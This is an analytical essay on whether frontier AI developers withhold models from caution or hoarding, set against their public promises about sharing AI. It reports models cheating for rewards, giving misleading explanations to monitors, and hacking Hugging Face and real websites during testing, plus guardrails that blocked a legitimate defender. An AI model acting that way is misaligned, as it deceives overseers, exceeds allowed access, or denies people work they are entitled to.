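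OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date. It had sold an earlier mathematics model soon after showing what that model could do. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work of an internal version of Astra. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about 2,000 dollars at the prices of Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra the following month, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers got access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

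The August case shows that OpenAI sometimes withholds a model only while preparing to sell it. Its newer mathematics model has taken longer, and press reports still described it as unreleased in late November, seven weeks after the papers appeared. The delay could be due to safety testing, a shortage of chips or a wish to stay ahead in research.

### Staff debates about keeping models internal

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to a summary by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

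Besides misuse by customers, they were concerned about the behaviour of the models themselves. Models could learn to cheat to earn rewards in training, and some of the most advanced reportedly gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that in some tests people had found the systems difficult or even impossible to control.

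OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might delay or withhold models even if doing so hurt its business. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company ruled out keeping future models internal.

Good evidence supports Anthropic's point. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to Mowshowitz, found 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended access to the open internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. None of these incidents involved customers. Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but does little to contain a model that its own developer cannot control.

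The companies are also considering offering advanced systems only through applications for business, science and mathematics, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Big Technology recommended nearly the same strategy for profit, which was to keep the model and sell what it can make. A safety team and a sales team could therefore support this plan for different reasons. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and this plan would make it hard for them or anyone else to tell whether that had happened.

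### How an outsider could tell caution from hoarding

Outsiders cannot tell why a developer withheld a model just from the fact that it did. Anthropic would have withheld Mythos Preview if it feared hackers or if it wanted a few months' advantage in research, and it may have had both motives. Sometimes the government is the cause. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

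Better evidence comes from actions that a cautious developer would take but a hoarder would be reluctant to take. One is to withhold only what is dangerous, as Anthropic does with Fable by blocking certain uses and selling access for the rest. If a developer withheld a whole model because of the model's hacking skills, when it could have blocked those skills alone, there would be more reason to suspect it of hoarding.

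If a developer says it is withholding a model because the model might escape control, limits on its own use also help show whether it is sincere. That danger exists inside the company too, so a developer that really feared it would accept slower research. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that it paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks and kept some of it on hold after that. Business Today reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These delays are hard to explain as hoarding, although outsiders cannot tell how much research time was lost. It would be unfair to expect such limits if the only danger were misuse by criminals, since a developer can reasonably trust its own staff with a model that it would not sell to strangers.

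Outside testers can check whether a danger is real if they get enough access and time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations. OpenAI let Britain's AI Security Institute test GPT-5.5, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify that the safeguards worked in the final version. Testing is also becoming more expensive, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that researchers were struggling to keep pace with new models.

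Without such checks, outsiders depend on the company's own judgement. METR found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it concluded in February that its best model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not requested one for the August report. Even a thorough test would only partly explain why a company keeps a model, because a model can be both dangerous and commercially valuable to keep.

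If a developer publishes its criteria in advance, it is harder for it to invent a reason for withholding a model afterwards. OpenAI had a written "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It slowed Astra's release when it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold, and later concluded that the model had. Outsiders could compare each step with the written rule. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to. The decision may have been wise, but nobody could have predicted it from the policy or worked out when it would end. Mowshowitz expects developers to change their thresholds when a model crosses one and still seems harmless, so outsiders would also need to see when a company had rewritten its rules and why.

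A release plan with a date would be the simplest test of whether a developer is hoarding its model, because a hoarder would have to either release the model or publicly break the plan. A deadline could also push a developer to release something unsafe. The developer could avoid this by promising to either release the model on that date or publish the test results that led it not to. OpenAI has made no such promise about its mathematics model, and Anthropic has said only that it has no plans to release Model 2.

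## What developers promise, and the reasons they give

Developers rarely promise to release a particular model by a particular date. They have written far more about their general aims, and most say that people everywhere should share in advanced AI. They may promise a share in the use of the models, the means of building them, the money made from them or decisions about them. Most make generous promises about use and vaguer ones about the rest.

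### OpenAI's promises since 2015

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. It said in its launch statement, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. In OpenAI's own copy of the statement, the sentence now ends "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The original wording gave the founders more room than today's page suggests, because it let them limit distribution they judged unsafe.

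The non-profit also has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns from 2016 to 2024. In 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", and in 2018 it dropped that sentence. By 2024 it had also dropped the aim of spreading AI's benefits widely and evenly, and said only that it would ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This aim is weaker because people can benefit from a model without being able to use it or having a say in what it does next, as a patient would from a drug discovered with a model that its developer withheld.

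In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also expected to publish less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons.

The Charter's most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to prevent a late race in which nobody had time for safety precautions. But keeping the promise would also concentrate AI development, because two companies would be working on one project. The promise also depends on OpenAI's opinion of its rival. OpenAI could agree that Anthropic was close to AGI and still refuse to help, either because it disliked Anthropic's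 values or because it thought itself closer.

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman published a personal post about why AI companies fight so bitterly. He blamed the "totalizing philosophy" of wanting to be the one who controls AGI, and compared its effect to that of the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings* (PC Gamer, *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly "and for no one to have the ring" (The Decoder, *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*). He wanted to do this by giving individuals more power and keeping the democratic system in control.

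Later that month, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Under the first, OpenAI would resist the concentration of power, and AI laboratories would not make the key decisions alone. The principles omit the undertaking to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it went further. Companies can collaborate on safety while still competing in other areas.

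The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not openly withdrawn the commitment. Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the principles he published leave this commitment out. Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* reports that he published them two days before opening arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of straying from its original mission.

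Under "adaptability", Altman also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In *Three Observations*, a post from February 2025, he expected people to get more control over the technology as AGI came closer, partly because developers would release more of it openly. He also warned there of unpopular limits for the sake of safety, so the newer text changes his emphasis more than it reverses his position. Still, the exception for resilience makes the promise of access hard to break, since OpenAI could use it to justify withholding almost any model.

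In June, Altman and Pachocki promised to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and rejected a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and "most of the upside". They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. They did not say that people would get the weights of their personal AGI, and if it ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could change it or switch it off.

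OpenAI's plans for sharing money depend mainly on governments. In April it announced that it would push for policies to "keep people first" as AI overtakes the smartest humans, according to a news report reposted on the forum europe.pub. OpenAI (2026) lists several in its June policy agenda, including tax reform, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and public wealth funds. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens, who could then profit from the growth of AI companies without buying shares. The agenda does not commit OpenAI to giving up a fixed part of its own profits, as a Windfall Clause would. Altman does promise "significant use" of the OpenAI charitable foundation's money, but for protecting society against AI's risks.

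### Anthropic and the structural argument

Amodei has written more about preventing abuses of power than about giving everyone access. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the actors he most feared might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted that it was awkward to include AI companies, since he runs one. A company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but it could use its products to manipulate millions of customers. The next month, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reported his unease at how power in the industry had become concentrated "overnight" and by accident.

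In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it would soon be unsafe to entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments. He proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block releases that posed unacceptable risks. He also proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses in the case. This would guarantee access where it matters a great deal, but only for people already facing such action.

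Under his plan, a country's access to chips would depend on its politics. Democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, and deny them to adversaries. He hoped the benefits would persuade other countries to meet the coalition's standards and join, ideally until the whole world belonged. Until then, people in China would go without the chips because of a government they did not choose.

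Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is more definite than anything in OpenAI's policy agenda, and it doesn't depend on a new law. But the founders decide where the money goes, and the pledge doesn't cover Anthropic's other shareholders.

In August 2026 Amodei had to defend his views on power after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*.

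Amodei replied that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not governments regulate it. Models improve predictably as developers add compute, so whoever can afford the most compute can train the best model and run the most copies of it. He wrote that open weights help a little but mostly shift power to those with the most chips, who are roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware suppliers.

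Suppose a developer has 30 times as many chips as a university, and its private model does twice as much useful work per chip as any model the university can get. The developer can then do 60 times as much work with AI. If it releases the weights, the ratio falls to 30. Amodei is right that this leaves a huge inequality. But the university can now run the model on its own chips or rent more from any of several cloud companies, and the developer can't cut it off or raise the price. Open weights therefore do much more against a monopolist that refuses to serve someone than against one that has more chips.

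Amodei would rather limit the leaders' power through rules that fall mainly on them. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a 500-million-dollar threshold. He compared good institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He also favoured slowing the best models while leaving followers free to catch up. Slowing the leaders would shrink their lead directly, which open weights from a follower cannot do.

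### Zuckerberg's manifesto

On 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto arguing that people are safest when many of them have superintelligence and can check one another. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He promised free versions for billions of people, a private mode in which even Meta could not see their data, and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute.

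His promise about weights is more modest. In 2024 he called open source necessary to keep power out of the hands of a few companies, but in a later letter he dwelt more on the risks (Fortune, 2025). The 2026 manifesto says that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon". Meta also intends to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*, but it already had a stronger model on the way.

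Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them. This would give a few more people a say, but not the people who use the models. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company.

He also conceded that self-improving AI could upset the balance he wants. A system that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. A developer that refused to build such a system would fall behind. He proposes that Meta and others build enough compute to run self-improving systems while still devoting the great majority of it to people's own goals.

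Giving personal agents a great majority of the compute may not be enough for them to do most of the work. If a self-improving system had 10% of the compute and was 100 times as efficient as the personal agents using the rest, it would do about 92% of the work. To keep it below half, people would have to limit it to less than 1% of the compute. If the developer passed each improvement on to the personal agents at once, they would do 90% of the work again. Each side's share therefore depends less on how many data centres Meta builds than on how quickly it shares what the self-improving system discovers, and Zuckerberg sets no timetable for that.

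### Google DeepMind and DeepSeek

Demis Hassabis's best-known proposals concern institutions. Besides the joint laboratory of the "Demis plan", he has suggested an AI body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it supervises. Amodei supports this idea. Unlike the joint laboratory, such a body could set common rules while leaving several developers in competition.

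DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, defended open release in a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 36Kr. He thought that keeping a model closed would only briefly stop rivals from catching up. He also thought that a company's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned, and that publishing helped to attract good people. This reasoning suits a developer with a lead of a few months or none. A developer with a long lead would give up more by publishing, and Alibaba's decision to keep its newest flagship closed suggests that Chinese developers may become less open as they get closer to the lead.

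### The promises side by side

The table sorts the main promises and proposals by what each developer would share. A dash means the statements described above do not cover that kind of sharing.

| Developer | Use of models | Weights, science and compute | Money | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A personal AGI for everyone | Open sharing in 2016; less publishing expected since 2018 | Public wealth funds and tax reform, through governments | Democratic processes; an international body able to slow development |
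| Anthropic | AI as good as the government's for people facing official action | Chips for allied democracies | 80% of the co-founders' wealth | Government power to block unsafe releases |
| Google DeepMind | Models for members of a joint laboratory | Joint research in that laboratory | – | An industry supervisor |
| Meta | Free versions for billions of people | Some open models | – | Directors' approval of safety criteria |
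| DeepSeek | – | Open weights and published methods | – | – |

Several of these proposals would let someone outside the company stop or slow a release, but none would let anyone force a developer to release a model it had decided to keep. Zuckerberg comes closest, proposing that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training. Officials would then know what a developer had and could use it, but the public would still not have access.

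### Does spreading power make people safer?

Altman has called broad access both the safest and the fairest path, according to Business Today's *AI For All*. Zuckerberg explains the reasoning with a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers than the other.

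The example works because both sides use the same skill and a judge enforces the result. It works less well if one side can buy more of that skill. Under Meta's own auction, a corporation could pay for thousands of times as much compute as the tenant it was suing. Both would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the corporation's could do a year's worth of thinking on the case while the tenant's did an hour's worth.

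Spreading power is a better defence against a coup by a small group with private models, but it doesn't require everyone to have the weights. Courts, legislators, the armed forces and a few competing developers could together check a would-be dictator, as long as the group could not cut off their access to AI. This argument supports having several independent holders of the best models, but it does little to settle whether there should be ten or a billion.

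A safety researcher at OpenAI made a broader case against central control in *All Watched Over* (2026), a personal post on Windows on Theory. Like Amodei, he agrees that ever-larger data centres push AI towards concentration, but he distrusts safety as a reason to accept it. He notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the National Security Agency was spying on Americans, but judges in hindsight that the loss of freedom was not worth it. He doubts that anyone can reach a decentralised future by centralised means. His examples are a good argument against giving a company or agency permanent control, but a weaker one against a delay of a few weeks with a fixed end, because much of the harm in both cases came from powers that officials kept using.

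Developers also have to stop AI systems from acting against everyone's wishes. Zuckerberg expects many agents with different goals to restrain one another. Platformer objects that he turns safety into a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Different agents might catch each other's faults, but if developers trained them by similar methods, they might have the same faults. Zuckerberg also argues that billions of people would not adopt personal agents unless developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. But people often adopt products with hidden defects, and an agent that behaved well in daily use could still fail in a new situation.

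### Legitimacy and fairness

Developers mostly agree that their own executives should not decide how the world uses advanced AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder" without having all the power. PC Gamer asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise AI. One answer is that whoever builds the models will inevitably have some influence over them. That makes it more important to specify who can overrule the builder. The phrase "democratic processes" leaves this unclear, because it could mean anything from a law to an online survey.

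Zuckerberg bases legitimacy on individual choice. He argues that people disagree about what makes a good life, so each person should direct their own AI. This is persuasive for decisions like how to learn a language or run a shop. But it can't be used to decide whether Meta should build a self-improving system, because that choice affects people who never use Meta's products. Even the people who do use them would not get a vote on it by directing their own AI.

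Fairness is the simplest reason to spread access. Altman described working towards prosperity for everyone as a moral obligation, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. OpenAI's policy agenda reports that more of its users earn under 100,000 dollars a year than over it, which is some evidence that ordinary people already benefit. Most workers earn less than that, though, so the figure mainly shows that ChatGPT is not a luxury. Free access also does little for a translator who loses her job to the same model. She would need a share of the money, which OpenAI relies on governments to provide through taxes and funds they have yet to create.

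Amodei also expects governments to act. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would have governments support many of them with long-term payments, perhaps funded by taxes on AI companies or higher taxes on capital gains. He and Altman both run companies that would probably have to pay more under such plans, which makes their support somewhat more credible. However, neither company would pay anything under them until a law passed.

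### Resilience and growth

Altman and Pachocki argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, and that if more people can use AI, more of them can build defences and repair what goes wrong. According to Noqta, the security researcher Niels Provos made a related case for open weights in June 2026. He argued that an organisation running a model on its own machines can keep the exact version it has tested and inspect all of the model's reasoning, and that no government order can take the model away. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 when the American government restricted it that month had no such protection.

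Provos's argument is a good reason to keep a capable open model as a backup, even if it trails the best closed ones. It also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's promise. If everyone depended on a personal AGI from one company, a single fault, bankruptcy or government order could affect them all. To guard against this, people would need access to models from several suppliers, or weights they could run themselves.

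Developers also have a commercial reason to promise wide use. Altman predicted in his April post that demand for AI would be "essentially uncapped". In his principles, he attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of compute to its belief in universal prosperity, but a company that only wanted more customers would buy the same chips. PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's manifesto and no mention of advertising, although Meta had just earned 59.36 billion dollars from advertising in one quarter. A personal agent that knows "everything you care about" could be very valuable to an advertising business, even if users can choose a private mode.

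The best reason to believe that developers will offer billions of people cheap or free use of their AI is probably that they expect to profit from it. The profit motive gives them much less reason to publish their best weights, hand over profits or let outsiders overrule them. The promise of cheap or free use is therefore the easiest in the table to believe, but it does the least to prevent a monopoly.

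### The case against releasing everything

The dispute over open weights sharpened in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the American government to leave open-weight models alone. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Noqta notes that Anthropic has a business interest in the dispute, because powerful open models make it harder to charge high prices.

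Amodei answered in a statement that Anthropic published. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But once a developer has released the weights, it can't take them back, and it can't easily add safeguards to a model that runs on other people's machines or see what they do with it.

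His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did when the United States rushed to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Giving everyone the same model would not solve this, because people cannot all vaccinate themselves as fast as a virus spreads. If one user in ten million wanted to start a pandemic, a model with a billion users would have a hundred who did, and only one would have to succeed.

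Zuckerberg replied to this kind of worry in his manifesto, arguing that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely used them to attack anyone, perhaps because there is little money in it. But attacks may have been rare partly because few people had the skill, which AI could supply. He also proposed controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of new medicines and changing course if harmful cases began to appear. If they did, Meta could tighten the safeguards overnight on a model running on its own servers, but not on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

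Zuckerberg and Amodei are closer on cybersecurity than their rhetoric suggests. Zuckerberg argues that software becomes more secure when everyone can search it for flaws, and a company can send out a fix much faster than a government can organise vaccinations. Both want defenders to get strong models early. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, and Zuckerberg would do it by giving the government unfinished models. They disagree about how long everyone else should wait. Zuckerberg thinks delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, while Amodei would hold back a model until it passed its tests.

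Amodei did not claim to know that open models are more dangerous in every field. He wanted the same compulsory tests for open and closed models above a certain capability, and none for weaker models. This is a reasonable way to settle the factual dispute, because a model that could not help someone make a virus could be released openly. But the tests would have to cover what people can do with the weights after removing the safeguards and training the model further. Open models would also have to meet a stricter standard than closed ones, because their developers could not correct a mistake after releasing the weights.

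### "Too powerful to distribute" or "too powerful to centralize"

In August, David Sacks summed up his quarrel with Anthropic by writing that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei says the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely is a false one. Anthropic sells access to Fable 5.2 to anyone, but keeps the weights and restricts the most dangerous uses. Most frontier developers likewise offer wide access while keeping central control, an option Sacks's contrast leaves out.

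Sacks's more practical complaint, as Kahn reports it, is that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Sacks argues that models would have to wait for approval, that China would not impose the same wait, and that Anthropic could cope with the rules better than a start-up. Kahn answers that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there has to follow more rules than an AI company does under federal law.

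Restaurants are much cheaper to start than frontier developers, so the comparison proves little about AI. A better reply to Sacks is that a company that can spend billions on chips can also pay for safety tests, so the cost of complying is unlikely to decide who competes. Delays in approval could matter more, particularly if officials approved a favoured company's models first, and Amodei's own proposal includes protection against political favouritism. But officials can already favour some companies without a licensing office. The American government restricted access to Fable 5 in June, when no such office existed.

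## How the promises compare with conduct

A developer that meant to keep advanced AI to itself would still have good reason to promise to share it, because the promise would reassure customers, recruits and regulators. Conduct is better evidence of what a developer intends, but only where sincere and insincere developers would behave differently.

### How much a promise or an act can show

Suppose 100 developers sincerely want to share advanced AI and 100 do not, and that 95 of the sincere ones and 90 of the insincere ones would say publicly that nobody should control it alone. Of the 185 developers who make the statement, 95 mean it, or 51%. Someone who initially thought a developer had a 50% chance of being sincere would therefore learn almost nothing from the statement.

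Now suppose 40 of the sincere developers and 10 of the insincere ones would give up a lot of money to keep AI from being concentrated. Of those 50 developers, 80% are sincere.

| What an observer sees (invented figures) | Sincere developers | Insincere developers | Chance that the developer is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It promises to share | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It does something costly | 40% | 10% | 80% |
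| It could do something costly and doesn't | 60% | 90% | 40% |

Repeating the promise helps little. Even if each statement were independent evidence, ten of them would raise the chance to only 63%. They are not independent, because a company that has said something once will usually say it again.

An action is stronger evidence that a developer's promise is sincere the less likely an insincere developer would be to do the same, however much it costs. Running a free chatbot is expensive, but it attracts customers, so sincere and insincere developers would both do it. A developer can also be sincere about one kind of sharing and not another, and someone who made a sincere promise in 2016 may have changed their mind since. Private messages are often better evidence than public statements because the writers had less reason to pretend. But most of those about OpenAI came out through a lawsuit,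 and each side quoted the ones that helped it.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. The dispute made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later, he proposed using AI for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest future.

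Under his plan, a foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. So even in the first plan, OpenAI would have shared the use of AI far more widely than decisions about it.

In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, agreed in part. He wrote that if AI could improve very suddenly, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. It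 was "totally OK to not share the science", he wrote, and Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted his email in the main text of *OpenAI and Elon Musk* but ended the quotation just before the brackets.

In OpenAI's defence, Sutskever gave a safety reason in private, where he had no need to impress the public. The founders also did not completely hide their doubts. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that giving away research might not be the best approach in the long term. But in its tax return for that year, OpenAI still promised to "openly share" its plans and capabilities. Musk had written that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and the founders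 admitted in their drafts of it that the pay was low. People who accepted that pay to work in an open laboratory would surely have wanted to know that its founders expected it to become less open.

The emails support the accusation that OpenAI's founders benefited from an impression of openness they did not expect to last, but not the more serious accusation that they all meant to publish everything and later betrayed the idea.

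The emails from 2017 are about who would control OpenAI. In July, Sutskever listed what it needed in order to build safe AGI, including "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors, according to messages that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Buying up a scarce input is one way a leader could shut out its rivals.

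Two months later, Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's terms for turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, and his go-between reported that he was set on 50% to 60% of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, but thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk described his terms more mildly, writing that his initial control would "change quickly", leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Together, the emails suggest that Sutskever objected to one person controlling AGI but not to one organisation being far ahead.

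Sutskever and Brockman took a risk by objecting, because Musk was one of OpenAI's main donors. Nine minutes after their email, he replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. They had also offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. A more cynical explanation is that they wanted to keep their own influence. They admitted that hopes of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", a passage that OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints with its context. In the same entry, he called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. Ambition probably played a part, but it is hard to explain why they offered to make themselves easy to fire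 unless they also feared one-person control.

The same email is mixed evidence about Altman. Sutskever and Brockman credited him with holding firm on control when they had been ready to drop the matter. They also asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. At the trial Altman testified that the founders had not wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A defendant would say this whether he believed it or not, so his colleagues' private praise is stronger evidence than his testimony.

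### OpenAI's models since GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The next month it set up a company that could take investors' money. It released the full version's weights that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it did not release the weights of GPT-3, and customers could use the model only through OpenAI's servers.

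Concern about misuse and commercial interest both explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed at first. If OpenAI was worried only about misuse, it could have released GPT-3 once anyone could download a better model. By July 2024 Meta was giving away a far more capable one, so keeping GPT-3 closed no longer protected anyone. OpenAI still didn't release it, which commercial secrecy, or indifference to an old product, better explains.

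In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In January, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Altman had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Anyone who downloads the two models can keep running them, whatever OpenAI decides later. But they were well behind GPT-5, which OpenAI began selling two days later. A company that only wanted to stop programmers from switching to Chinese models would have released them too.

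OpenAI has the best record on wide use. A great many people use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI has kept its promise of wide use, but it would have had good commercial reasons to offer free access anyway.

### The claim that Anthropic would be the only private company

Gavin Baker had heard the prediction he attributed to Dario Amodei second-hand. Besides the executive who called the story nonsense, Sholto Douglas, who works on Anthropic's technical infrastructure, said it was completely false. According to Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*, Douglas pointed to Amodei's January essay, which warns against concentrated economic power.

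David Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not addressed the remark, although he could easily have denied it (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026). Xataka reports that Baker withdrew the claim but kept criticising Amodei's support for regulation. The withdrawal is not certain, because Kahn doesn't mention it and Xataka's article wrongly says that Amazon refused to sign the summer's letter on open-weight models.

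Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have denied the story whether it was true or not. Baker's investment firm had signed the letter on open weights, and Sacks had long been a critic of Anthropic. The people who supposedly heard the remark are unnamed in these accounts. Amodei may also have said something similar as a warning, as he often does in his public writing, and a listener could easily have repeated it as a boast.

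The claim is therefore weak evidence. Even if Amodei did make the prediction, he may not have been describing a plan. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that in September he said he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI and suggested that they govern it jointly with the state. That is also weak evidence, because he said it a month after the dispute, when he had a strong incentive to do so.

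### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has never made a practice of releasing the weights of its Claude models, so it has no history of openness to abandon. It lets others use the models on terms it sets.

The guardrails on Fable 5 sometimes block the people they are supposed to help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5. The guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM 5.2 instead and contained the attack quickly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Excessive caution is a likelier explanation than an attempt to capture the market, because a company attempting that would hardly have turned away a well-known customer in an emergency. But the caution left Hugging Face dependent on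 a model that Anthropic did not control.

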